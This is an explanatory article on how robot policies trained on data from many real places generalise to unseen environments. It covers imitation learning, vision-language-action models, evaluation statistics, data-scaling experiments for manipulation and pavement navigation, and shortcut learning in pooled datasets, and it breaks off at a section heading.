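# Training robots on diverse real-world data so that they work in unseen environments

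## Robot policies, and what counts as an unseen place

A robot policy is a learned program that turns camera images, joint positions and an instruction into robot movements. Most current policies learn by imitation. A person shows the robot how to do a task, a computer records the images and the movements, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements from similar images. Each recording is called a demonstration. People usually make demonstrations by teleoperation, steering the robot remotely with, for instance, a headset or motion-tracking gloves.

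Robot demonstrations are hard to collect. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* that robot data is very different from text because every movement has to be physically possible, each one is specific to a particular robot body, and a failure can damage the hardware or the room. So the number of recordings tends to grow faster than the number of places. BridgeData V2, a widely used collection, holds roughly sixty thousand demonstrations from only 24 environments. A policy trained on such data often works in the places where the data was recorded and fails elsewhere. An unseen environment is a room, building or street from which no training data came. Much recent work is based on the hope that recordings from enough real places will let a policy work in unseen ones.

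### Learning from demonstrations

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describe the usual training objective. Written as an average over $N$ recorded moments, it is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_i \mid \mathbf{o}_i, \ell_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{o}_i$ is the observation at moment $i$, which consists of the image from each camera and the positions of the robot's joints. The instruction, such as "put the dishes in the sink", is $\ell_i$. The action chunk $\mathbf{a}_i$ is the short sequence of movements that the demonstrator made from that moment on. $\pi_\theta(\mathbf{a}_i \mid \mathbf{o}_i, \ell_i)$ is the probability (strictly a density, for continuous movements) that the policy gives to that chunk, given the observation and instruction. $\theta$ is the network's adjustable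 weights, and $\theta^{*}$ is the setting with the highest average. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the demonstrated movements as probable as possible.

The average covers only the demonstrations, so situations missing from the recordings don't affect the weights. The formula also has no term for finishing the task. A policy scores well by resembling the demonstrator, which is a poor guide to success. *Physical AI*, a survey by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), describes a comparison of six saved versions of Google robot policies. The policies' error in predicting recorded actions correlated only weakly with success on the real robot (an average correlation of 0.31), while scores from a visually matched simulator correlated at 0.92.

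Predicting a chunk instead of a single movement keeps successive movements consistent and saves computation. The π0.5 model sends its robots 50 commands a second, so a 50-step chunk would cover one second. But the longer the robot follows a chunk before computing a new one, the older the images its movements are based on. Even current images may not show something the robot needs to know.

### Vision-language-action models

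A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built by extending a model already trained on images and text, mostly from the web, to output robot actions. Web data covers far more mugs, drawers and phrasings than any robot dataset. Google trained RT-2 (2023) on web data and robot recordings together so that some of what it learned from the web would carry over into movement. OpenVLA, an openly released model with 7 billion weights, was later trained on about 970,000 real demonstrations. Developers often pre-train such models on broad data, then post-train them to adapt them to particular robots and instructions.

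One common way to get movements out of such a model is to treat them as text. A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. RT-2 and OpenVLA divide the range of each movement coordinate into bins and output seven bin numbers per step, six for the displacement and rotation of the hand and one for the gripper. This reuses the language model's existing machinery, but movements can be no more precise than the width of a bin, and long chunks need many tokens, such as 350 for fifty steps of seven coordinates. FAST compresses the chunk first, much as image formats compress smooth areas of a photograph. According to Gao, Gautam and colleagues, a version of Physical Intelligence's earlier π0 model trained with FAST matched the original with roughly a fifth of the computing time for training, though it still had to generate its tokens one by one when running.

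The other common method, flow matching, produces continuous numbers directly. Training blends a demonstrated chunk $\mathbf{a}$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $\sigma\epsilon + (1-\sigma)\mathbf{a}$, with $\sigma$ between 0 and 1. The network receives the blend, the images and the instruction, and learns to predict $\epsilon - \mathbf{a}$, the direction from the chunk to the noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the opposite direction, ten in π0.5, until it reaches a clean chunk. Different starting noise can give different chunks. This helps when demonstrators pick up a cup sometimes by the handle and sometimes by the rim, because a policy that averages the two grasps may miss both.

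How much this helps depends on the task. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks, a version of OpenVLA that directly predicted a single chunk of actions succeeded in 95.3% of trials, while one that used diffusion, a close relative of flow matching, succeeded in 95.4%. Black and colleagues combine the two main methods by pre-training with tokens for speed and adding flow matching in post-training for smooth control.

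### Why a policy fails in the next room

Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those a policy encounters in use. A new room causes it from the first image, since the counter, the light and the cups all look different. But a policy can also cause it in the room where it was trained, because each movement changes what the cameras will show next. If the gripper stops a centimetre short of the cup, the cameras record an image unlike any in the demonstrations. The policy's next prediction is then worse, and the error grows.

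Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the classic account of how a policy's errors compound. Suppose a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ (not the noise $\epsilon$ above) at each step, measured on the situations the expert visits. If errors did not affect later steps, the policy would make $T\epsilon$ errors on average in a task of $T$ steps. But one error may carry the robot into situations where it errs at every remaining step, so the worst case is $T^2\epsilon$. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 500 steps, the policy would make 0.5 errors on average in the first case and up to 250 in the second. Their method, DAgger, runs the learned policy, has the expert label the right action in each situation it reaches, adds those labels to the data and trains again. The expected number of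 errors can then grow in proportion to $T$. DAgger works, but it needs an expert on hand wherever the policy makes mistakes, which is awkward in places like a stranger's kitchen.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitating robot's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous quantities, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to smooth policies that pick one action at a time with little or no randomness. Policies that commit to chunks of actions or sample from a richer distribution, as diffusion policies do, can avoid this growth, and both did better in the paper's simulations. Plain imitation also avoids it if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough variety of states during the task. The theorem does not cover variety of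 buildings, so it does not prove that a policy trained on data from many homes will work in a new one.

Small changes can make a narrowly trained policy fail. In *HumDex*, Heng, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to pick up a bread roll and put it in a basket, using 50 teleoperated episodes with the roll always in the same position on a plain table. They then ran 30 trials in each of four settings, changing one thing at a time.

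| Setting | Robot data only | Human recordings first, then robot data |
|---|---|---|
| As in the robot data | 29/30 | 30/30 |
| New position | 12/30 | 21/30 |
| New object | 10/30 | 20/30 |
| New background | 9/30 | 25/30 |

The new background was a different tablecloth. The robot had to make the same movement as before, but the policy succeeded only one third as often.

The right-hand column comes from a policy that first trained on 700 recordings of people doing the task with varied positions, objects and backgrounds. This policy recovered much of the loss, but the test conditions were new only to the robot data. The human recordings had already covered the same range of positions, the test objects and the same kinds of background. The comparison therefore supports only the claim that variety in training helps with the same variety in testing. It does not show how the policy would handle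 a tablecloth that appeared in neither the human recordings nor the robot data.

### Six ways to be new

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean many things. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) call its measurement "the Wild West of modern robotics" in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*. They start from a base task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classify each change to it. A change is visual if the first camera image differs, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. Many changes fit more than one of these categories, and the full taxonomy has 22 kinds of change. A coarser division is enough for the question of unseen places.

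| What is new | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" |
|---|---|
| Object | A zucchini replaces the carrot |
| Background | Another tablecloth, other lighting, stray objects nearby |
| Room | Another kitchen, with its own counter height, clutter and crockery |
| Instruction | "Put the orange object on the plate" |
| Task | An action the data never paired with the object, such as rotating it |
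| Robot | Another arm or gripper, that is, another embodiment |

Some of these are harder than others. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues trained three open VLAs on 120 demonstrations each of four base tasks, recorded in a replica of a sink scene from BridgeData V2. They ran 885 trials, all in that one scene, on the four base tasks and 55 variations. The policies struggled with most kinds of variation. Changes in appearance alone did less harm than changes that required a different movement, except that moving the camera was hard for all the policies. Rewordings and indirect descriptions also caused many failures, which is surprising in models built on language models.

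A new room usually brings several of these changes at once, and their effects compound. Gao, Gautam and colleagues cite THE COLOSSEUM, a simulated benchmark in which single changes cut the success of five models by 30 to 50% relative to their normal level, and combined changes cut it by at least 75%. A policy that can handle a new tablecloth or a new object in separate tests may therefore still fail in a real kitchen.

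The term "zero-shot" obscures these distinctions because it means only that a policy faces something new without further training on it, and what is new varies from paper to paper. In BC-Z, an influential 2022 system, it was the task. *PAIR* (2026) applies the term to policies tested with altered cameras, lighting and object layouts in a simulator. In *SceneSmith* (2026), a policy trained mainly on real-world data is tested in computer-generated rooms. For homes and kitchens, the useful sense is narrower: no further training on data from the test place. Fine-tuning, by contrast, means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data for a particular robot, task or place. Even in a strict zero-shot test in a new home, the objects, the task or the robot may or may not be new, so a study has to report which were.

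### Testing where the robot trained

Black and colleagues observe that VLAs "are still typically evaluated in environments that closely match their training data", so they tested π0.5 in homes that were not in its data. Such evaluations are common because a fixed table in one laboratory is the easiest way to get comparable numbers. Somebody has to reset the scene and judge the outcome after each real trial, and results vary between sites and between days. *How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), which draws lessons from a robot competition, concludes that real trials provide the evidence that matters but are too costly and sparse to guide the many decisions made during development.

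Tests of this kind are still useful for showing that the hardware, data and learning method together can produce the skill at all, and for comparing two learning methods fairly on identical data. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) likewise describes LIBERO and similar simulated suites as tools for comparing algorithms rather than measuring general competence.

A high benchmark score does not necessarily show that a robot policy understands its task. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring above 90% on the standard LIBERO test fell to 0.0% after changes to the objects, starting positions, instructions and surroundings. Some made the same grasping motion even after the researchers replaced the target with an irrelevant item, and gave the same output when the instruction was gibberish. Those models had largely memorised movements. Other policies that score well in familiar conditions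 have not necessarily done the same, but those scores alone can't show which ones have. CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, is a better test of this because policies in its hardest setting train in three environments and are tested in a fourth.

### The scores, and how far to trust them

Studies of robot policies report three scores. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. Task progress is the share of a task's steps that the robot completed. In the π0.5 tests, for example, putting half the dishes in the sink counts as about 50%. The instruction-following rate is the share of trials in which the robot attempted what it was told to do, even if it failed. If a robot is asked for a spoon, picks it up and drops it on the floor, the trial counts towards the instruction-following rate but not the success rate.

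Task progress and success rate can differ widely. A robot that puts three of four plates in the sink every time has 75% task progress and a success rate of zero. Long tasks widen the gap, since a robot that completes each of ten steps 95% of the time will complete all ten only about 60% of the time. Success rate also depends on rules that papers do not always state, such as the time limit and whether a task still counts as a success if the robot needed a second attempt or human help.

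Then there is chance. Suppose a policy succeeds in 8 of 10 trials in a new kitchen. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, which *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) sets out for exactly this number of trials, gives the range of true success rates compatible with the result:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

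With $\hat{p}=0.8$, $n=10$ and $z=1.96$ (the value for 95% confidence), the numerator is $0.992 \pm 0.314$ and the denominator is 1.384, so the interval runs from 49% to 94%. A policy that fails half the time could produce this result, and so could one that fails 6% of the time. Five successes in ten trials give an interval of 24% to 76%, so scores of 8 and 5 out of 10 do not settle which policy is better.

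By the same calculation, the HumDex robot-only policy's 29 successes in 30 trials correspond to a success rate of 83–99%, and its 9 in 30 on a new tablecloth to 17–48%. These ranges don't overlap, so the drop is real. The ranges for new positions, objects and backgrounds overlap heavily, so the results don't support ranking those three by difficulty.

Detecting small differences between policies takes far more trials than most studies run. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task to reduce the margin of error to about ten percentage points either way. Gao, Gautam and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 trials of each. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that typical evaluations use fewer than 15.

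These intervals also assume that the trials are independent draws from the conditions of interest, but trials in one room are not independent draws from all rooms. A hundred attempts in one kitchen give a precise estimate of the success rate there but little information about other kitchens. Where places differ a lot, ten trials in each of ten kitchens give a better estimate of the success rate across kitchens than a hundred in one.

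## Two experiments that vary the number of training environments

To find out whether training data from more places helps a policy work in new ones, researchers have to train a series of policies that differ only in how many places their data came from, then test them all somewhere new. Each policy has to be trained separately and tested in its own round of real-world trials, which is probably why, as Gao, Gautam and colleagues note, controlled studies remain rare in robot learning. Two of the most thorough studies use an arm that handles objects on a table and a small wheeled robot that drives along pavements, respectively.

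### Pouring water and moving mice

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, first posted in October 2024, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University studied how well a policy copes with new places and objects as the number of places and objects in its training data grows. Each policy does a single task and takes no instructions.

Most of the work used two tasks. In Pour Water, the robot picks up a capped drinks bottle, tips it over a mug as if pouring, and sets it down on a red coaster nine centimetres across. In Mouse Arrangement, it picks up a computer mouse and places it facing forwards on a mouse pad, sometimes nudging the mouse straight before gripping it.

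No existing dataset covered enough places for a single task, so the team recorded its own. It used the best-known design of handheld gripper with a camera, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which lets a person record demonstrations without a robot. Software works out the gripper's path from the video, and about 90% of the recordings were usable. A handheld gripper is far easier to carry between buildings than a robot arm. It also avoids the problems caused by moving a camera, because the camera sits on the gripper both in the recordings and on the robot.

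The team recorded three sets of data for each task, aiming for 120 demonstrations per object or place:

- 32 different objects in one place, for testing with 8 new objects in that same place
- one object in 32 different places, for testing with that object in 8 new places
- 32 places with a different object in each, for testing in 8 new places with two new objects in each

An "object" means everything the task needs, such as a bottle and its mug. From each set, the researchers trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 objects or places, using anywhere from all of the demonstrations down to one thirty-second of them. They skipped combinations that left only about 100 demonstrations or fewer, which left 21 policies per set. They tested each policy in 40 trials, five for each new object or place. In total, the team collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 trials on a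 real robot.

A tester gave each step of a trial between 0 and 3 points. For example, a bottle that slips out as the gripper lifts it earns 1 point, and a clean grasp earns 3. The total divided by the maximum gives a normalised score between 0 and 1, which resembles task progress but also gives partial credit within a step. These scores depend on the tester's judgement, so the team ran the tests blind. They ran all 21 policies in shuffled order from one object position before moving the object to the next.

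*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), the first version of the paper, lists the raw scores. Divided by the maximum, the scores for policies that used all the demonstrations are:

| Training places | Pour Water, new place | Mouse Arrangement, new place | Pour Water, new place and object | Mouse Arrangement, new place and object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
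| 2 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.92 |

Policies trained in a single place barely worked elsewhere. Policies trained in 32 places, with the same method and the same kind of robot, completed most of both tasks in rooms absent from the training data. Scores are comparable within a column, where the policies faced the same starting positions, but not strictly comparable across columns, because the team tested each set in a separate batch with different positions.

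### The power law

Lin and colleagues summarised each column, and the matching results for new objects, with a power law:

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha}$$

$X$ is the number of training objects, places, or places that each have their own object. $Y$ is the gap to a perfect score, 1 minus the normalised score. $\beta$ is the curve's value of $Y$ at $X=1$, and the exponent $\alpha$ is negative because the gap shrinks as $X$ grows. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log Y = \alpha \log X + \log \beta$, so the researchers could fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by linear regression.

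Suppose the exponent is −0.5 and a policy trained in 8 places scores 0.6, a gap of 0.4. Training in 32 places multiplies $X$ by 4, and $4^{-0.5}$ is one half, so the gap falls to 0.2. Each further halving also takes four times as many places, so a gap of 0.1 requires 128 places and a gap of 0.05 requires 512.

The fitted exponents were mostly steeper than that. The percentages show how much of the remaining gap disappears each time the number doubles.

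| What varied in training | Pour Water | Mouse Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | −0.703 (39%) | −0.697 (38%) |
| Places | −0.844 (44%) | −0.466 (28%) |
| Both together | −0.579 (33%) | −0.683 (38%) |

The correlations between the logarithms ran from −0.94 to −0.99, where −1 would be a perfect line. The exponents for objects are nearly the same in the two tasks, but those for places differ a lot. Varying places gave the steepest curve for pouring and the shallowest for the mouse task, so it would be unwise to use an exponent from one task to plan data collection for another.

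### More demonstrations in the same places

Policies trained in more places also had more demonstrations, so separating the two effects requires comparing policies that used only a fraction of the data. With roughly 850 demonstrations of Pour Water, the score in new places was 0.69 when the demonstrations came from 8 places and 0.96 when they came from 32. Quadrupling the demonstrations in those 32 places, to about 3,400, left the score at 0.96. For Mouse Arrangement, spreading the same amount of data over 32 places instead of 8 raised the score from 0.60 to 0.78. Quadrupling the data then raised it to 0.87, a gain about half as large.

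The team also tested the effect of quantity by training eight policies on between 64 and 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places with four objects in each. The Pour Water score rose from 0.48 with 64 demonstrations to 0.78 with 400, and was 0.73 with 6,400. The Mouse Arrangement score rose from 0.29 with 64 demonstrations to 0.63 with 400, and was still 0.63 with 6,400. Power-law fits to these results were poor, with correlations of −0.62 and −0.79, and Lin and colleagues concluded that scores follow no clear power law in the number of demonstrations when the set of places is fixed. In data with one object per place, scores levelled off at about 400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32, or about 50 per place.

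A likely explanation is that fifty demonstrations already cover most of what one room can teach about a simple task. The fifty-first shows the same table under the same light, and does nothing to prepare the policy for another table. (Hours of recordings of people at work may scale differently, if the extra hours also bring in extra places.)

### A recipe for collecting data

The researchers tested whether a collector who has travelled to a new place should record several objects there. With only one training place, using four objects instead of one raised the Pour Water score from 0.14 to 0.36 and the Mouse Arrangement score from 0.18 to 0.31. With 16 places, four objects per place did no better than one, scoring 0.73 against 0.74 on Pour Water and 0.63 against 0.70 on Mouse Arrangement.

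They therefore advise visiting as many different places as possible, using one object in each, and recording about 50 demonstrations per place. They suggest that 32 places are generally enough for tasks of this difficulty. To test this advice, they applied it to two new tasks, folding a towel and pulling a charger out of a power strip. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. The table gives success rates over 40 trials in 8 unseen places with unseen objects.

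| Task | Success rate | Worst place | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour Water | 85% | 40% | 100% |
| Mouse Arrangement | 92.5% | 80% | 100% |
| Fold Towels | 87.5% | 60% | 100% |
| Unplug Charger | 90% | 60% | 100% |

These success rates are high for a strict test, in which the robot had no training data from the test place and handled a new object. The scoring was fairly lenient in one respect, since a mouse that landed only partly on its pad counted as a success. With 40 trials, the 95% Wilson interval is 71–93% for a success rate of 85% and 80–97% for 92.5%, so the results don't show that any of the four tasks is easier than another. The differences between places are based on only five trials in each.

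The towel and charger results matter most because the team had not used those tasks to work out the recipe. The 90% figures show that the recipe was sufficient for both tasks, but the team trained no narrow policy on either for comparison, so the evidence that variety was the reason comes from the first two tasks. All four tasks also used the same eight test places.

### How far the curve can be trusted

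Each line is fitted to six data points, from 1 to 32 training places. Any quantity that falls steadily over five doublings will look fairly straight on logarithmic axes, so the high correlations are weaker evidence for a power law in particular than they seem. The points also scatter. For Mouse Arrangement, the score in new places was 0.60 with both 4 and 8 training places. The formula breaks down at the low end. With one training place, the Mouse Arrangement curve for new places and objects gives a gap of 1.26, which would mean a score below zero. The measured gap was 0.88.

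The high end is more important, because that is where people want to use the curve. The fit has no term for errors that remain however many places the data covers. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. A version with such a floor would be

$$Y = \beta X^{\alpha} + Y_\infty$$

and they judged that six points could not support a third parameter. This is reasonable statistics, but it leaves the forecasts exposed. They calculate that a score of 0.99 on Mouse Arrangement in new places with new objects would take 1,191 training places, which is 37 times more than they had. The same calculation for Pour Water gives about 3,200. Suppose that 0.03 of the gap came from something that more rooms can't fix, such as small errors in the handheld gripper's tracking. The curve up to 32 places would look much the same, since the gap there is still 0.08, but no number of places would bring the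 score to 0.99.

*RoboPocket* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the Mouse Arrangement test with its own smartphone-based gripper, using 1,600 demonstrations collected across 64 places with their own objects. Performance in unfamiliar conditions again improved with variety, with correlations of −0.962 and −0.882. This is useful support, although the two papers share an author, Chuan Wen, and 64 places is far fewer than 1,191.

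Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Choose What to Manipulate*, found a ceiling instead. They gave their policies a box drawn around the target object and trained them on up to 16 kinds of object, with 6,400 demonstrations over four real tasks. Scores in unseen places with unseen objects improved and then levelled off, with the best policies succeeding about 85% of the time. This doesn't directly contradict the power law for places, because Wu and colleagues increased the number of kinds of object but recorded each task in only four places. The scores may have levelled off because the training data covered too few places. But the result does show why the missing term matters to anybody planning a large data collection.

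The results also depended on pre-training. The policies' vision network, DINOv2, had already learned from a very large number of ordinary images. When the team trained the same network from scratch on Pour Water data from 32 places, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03. Keeping the pre-trained network but freezing its weights gave 0.00. Data from 32 places was therefore enough to adapt a pre-trained network to this task, but far too little to train one from scratch.

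The tasks were also simple and did not require much precision. *The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied in simulation how the precision a task requires affects the number of demonstrations needed. The robot worked in one scene with randomised layouts, and failures fell as a power of the number of demonstrations. When a peg had 10 millimetres of clearance in its hole, the exponent was −0.72, so halving the failures took about 2.6 times as many demonstrations. At 4 millimetres the exponent was −0.19, and halving them took about 38 times as many. Fifty demonstrations per place may therefore be plenty for putting a mouse on a pad but far too few for plugging in a cable. Lin and colleagues express the same reservation about more dexterous tasks.

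### Pavement robots in 35 countries

A small team with a handheld gripper can collect data in a few dozen places. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) covers many more by using data from a game in which members of the public steer small wheeled robots over the internet. The company FrodoBots AI runs the game with robots in many countries. Each robot drives around its home base, so the recordings are clustered by location.

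The researchers started with about 8,000 hours of driving and removed stretches where the robot stood still or a sensor dropped out. This left 4,565 hours from 161 locations in 35 countries, including city streets, suburbs, parks, campuses and countryside. They assigned two recordings to the same location if their GPS positions came within 100 metres of each other, or if a chain of such recordings connected them. They excluded everything recorded within 95 kilometres of a test site from the training data. The largest training set had 3,600 hours from 153 locations.

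The task was to drive to a set of coordinates without a map. The policy received the front camera image and the distance and direction to the goal, and output an action chunk of ten commands for the next second. Each command was a forward speed and a turning speed. The policy was a simple network that predicted the commands directly. Diffusion and flow-matching policies did slightly worse, perhaps because they can reproduce many different ways of driving, including the mistakes of amateur drivers.

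The tests took place in Suomela and colleagues' four test cities: Wuhan in China, Kisumu in Kenya, Port Louis in Mauritius and Selebi-Phikwe in Botswana. They used the same type of robot as in the training data. Each city had one route of 250 to 400 metres, and the four routes together contained 30 segments of 30 to 90 metres. A segment counted as a success if the robot came within 10 metres of its end point, a loose margin that allows for GPS error. It counted as a failure if the robot got stuck after a collision, left the route permanently, or needed its operator to prevent harm. Each policy drove every route three times, for a total of 90 segment attempts per policy. The whole project involved 125 kilometres and 120 hours of driving.

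### Places against hours

To separate the effect of data quantity from that of geographic diversity, the researchers trained 21 policies, varying the number of locations and the hours of data from each. Some comparisons held the total hours fixed, for example by drawing 128 hours from increasing numbers of locations. Others held the hours per location fixed, so the total grew with each new location. A third set kept the same locations and added hours.

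Success rates rose with the number of locations, whether or not the total hours of data also increased. Adding hours from the same locations had a negligible effect. Suomela and colleagues estimate that extra hours had stopped helping by 2 hours per location. That is below the range they tested, so the experiment doesn't show how little data per location would have been enough.

They fitted the same kind of power law to the failure rate. With the total held at 128 hours, the exponent was −0.229, so doubling the number of locations cuts the failure rate by about 15% ($2^{-0.229} \approx 0.85$). A policy that failed on 30% of segments would fail on about 26% with twice as many locations and about 16% with sixteen times as many. Halving the failure rate would take about 20 times as many locations. This part of the study tested up to 64 locations, and the curve had not flattened by then.

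Any one of these steps is too small to detect with 90 attempts per policy, where a failure rate of 30% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so the evidence is the trend across many policies. Policies trained on 8 locations were an exception to the trend. They did worse than policies trained on the next smaller and next larger sets, and in Kisumu they got stuck turning in circles. The problem disappeared when the team added more locations, and the team suspects that some of the locations had poor data. Each larger training set contained the smaller ones, as in the work of Lin and colleagues, so an unlucky choice of locations early in the series can affect several results. Training on several random draws of locations at each size would show how much the choice matters, but would require several times as much driving.

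### Compared with training in the test place

A policy for an unseen place is only worth having if it comes reasonably close to one whose developers collected data on the spot. Suomela and colleagues made this comparison with three kinds of policy:

| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| The same, plus 25 hours from each test place | 0.67 | 123 m |
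| 25 hours from the test place only | 1.86 | 39 m |

The policy trained without data from the test places succeeded almost as often as the one trained on both kinds of data, and clearly more often than the policies trained only on data from the test place. The researchers conclude that varied data can largely remove the need to collect demonstrations where a robot will work.

This is a little generous. The two large-data policies performed similarly on segments, but the one with local data drove nearly twice as far before its first failure and needed about a fifth fewer interventions. Since 64 metres is only about a fifth of a typical test route, a robot without local data would rarely have finished one unaided. Its most common failure was leaving the route, for instance by taking a wrong turn at a junction or failing to turn round when the goal changed.

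The policies trained only on local data were also a weak comparison group. They tended to memorise the recorded route and ignore the goal. That did no harm in Kisumu, where the route never crosses itself. In Wuhan, the route passes through the same spot several times with different goals, and the robot often took the wrong branch. The policy for Selebi-Phikwe always drove straight ahead and never succeeded, and the team could not find out why. Beating these policies is therefore less impressive than nearly matching the policy trained on both kinds of data.

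### Where the studies agree, and what driving leaves out

The two groups used different robots, tasks and ways of collecting data but reached the same broad result. A fixed amount of data works better in new places when it comes from more places. Extra data from places already covered soon stops helping, after about 50 demonstrations in one case and 2 hours or less in the other. Failures fall roughly as a power of the number of places. The agreement between such different experiments is more persuasive than either curve alone. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) also cites a later experiment with 3 to 104 training locations, in which performance in unseen homes generally improved as the number of locations increased.

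Doubling the number of training environments removed 28–44% of the gap when Lin and colleagues varied the places, whether or not they also varied the objects, but only about 15% of the failures for the pavement robots. These figures are not directly comparable, because Lin and colleagues used partial-credit scores and added data with each new place, while the pavement study used success rates and kept the total amount of data fixed. The difference is still a reason not to expect one universal exponent. The studies also tested in only eight and four places, respectively, which limits how confidently their results can be extended to all rooms or all streets.

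We can infer little about handling objects from driving results. A robot arm has to make contact in the right spot with the right grip, whereas a pavement robot has to avoid contact. The driving policy outputs two numbers per command and can recover from being metres off its line, but a slight position error is enough to make an arm fail to grasp a computer mouse. The number of locations is also a fair measure of overall variety in driving data, because the objects the robot encounters change with the location. In a kitchen, the objects can vary separately from the room.

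An experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) trained on 1 to 16 scenes with a single object, using two methods of improving an existing policy. More scenes raised success in unseen scenes by 36.5 percentage points with one method and 31 with the other. On unseen objects, though, both methods at first left the policy worse than before the extra training, and only one recovered as the number of scenes grew. When training instead varied the objects, with one scene for each, the better method outperformed the original policy on unseen objects once it had trained on eight objects. A robot trained in many kitchens but with only one mug may therefore still struggle with a different mug. Lin and colleagues' recipe avoids this by using a new object in each new environment.

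Neither study tested whether robots can follow instructions. Each of the arm's policies was trained on one task, and the pavement robots followed coordinates. Testing whether more varied training environments also help a robot follow instructions in an unfamiliar home would require policies that are each trained on many tasks.

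## Why pooled robot data can fail to generalise

A policy that follows many instructions needs more demonstrations than one laboratory can easily record, so researchers often combine datasets from many laboratories. The pouring and pavement experiments suggest that training in many places helps a policy work in new ones, but they kept the task the same while the places changed. In pooled data, the task, room, camera and robot usually change together, so a policy can guess the task from the look of the room and ignore the instruction.

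### Open X-Embodiment

The best-known pool of robot data is Open X-Embodiment (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), which combines 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories in one format. It holds more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged ones.

Each laboratory had recorded its own tasks in its own rooms with its own cameras, and the team aligned the data only roughly. They picked one camera view per dataset and expressed every movement in RT-2's seven-number format, but they did not align the coordinate frames, and the numbers stand for positions in some datasets and velocities in others. The same seven numbers can therefore make two robots move very differently. To predict the right numbers, a policy has to work out which laboratory's set-up the image shows, so training rewards it for recognising where a recording came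 from.

Pooling data from different robots can teach a robot new skills without making it better in new surroundings. O'Neill and colleagues compared RT-2, trained on recordings from Google's robot, with RT-2-X, the same model trained on recordings from nine types of robot arm. On Google's robot, pooling raised success from 27.3% to 75.8% on tasks that appeared only in another robot's data. Most of this gain disappeared when the team left out the dataset containing those tasks. On unseen objects, backgrounds and environments, RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%. The team had expected this because RT-2's web pre-training already helped it with such changes.

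### Narrow parts with gaps between them

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* that the structure of the pool partly explains why policies fail to generalise. In a simulator, they gave three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment the instruction "put the spoon on the towel", a task from BridgeData V2. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task found only in Google's part of the pool.

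This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that correlates with the right answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. Xing and colleagues attribute it to too little variety within each part of the pool and too little similarity between the parts, which they call fragmentation.

To measure both, they took 27 carefully selected parts of Open X-Embodiment and used pre-trained vision networks to turn the first image of each recording into a list of numbers. Similar images get similar lists. The diversity of one part is

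$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-t\lVert x-y\rVert^2}\right]}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the lists for two randomly chosen recordings, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over such pairs, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as alike. A part whose images are all identical scores 1, and the score rises as the images spread out. Applying the same formula to pairs from different parts gives the disparity between them.

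Every part of the pool was far less diverse than the image collections used to train vision models. Even DROID, a newer dataset built to increase variety, was several orders of magnitude less diverse than those collections. Most parts contained fewer than ten tasks. Images from different parts formed separate clusters, and only 165 of the pool's 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one part.

The comparison with image collections is a little unfair, since web photographs include animals, landscapes and much else that a kitchen robot doesn't need to recognise. It shows that robot data is narrow, but not how much variety would be enough. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements also leave out some things that matter for the task, such as where objects lie and how the robot can grip them.

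### How the two faults create shortcuts

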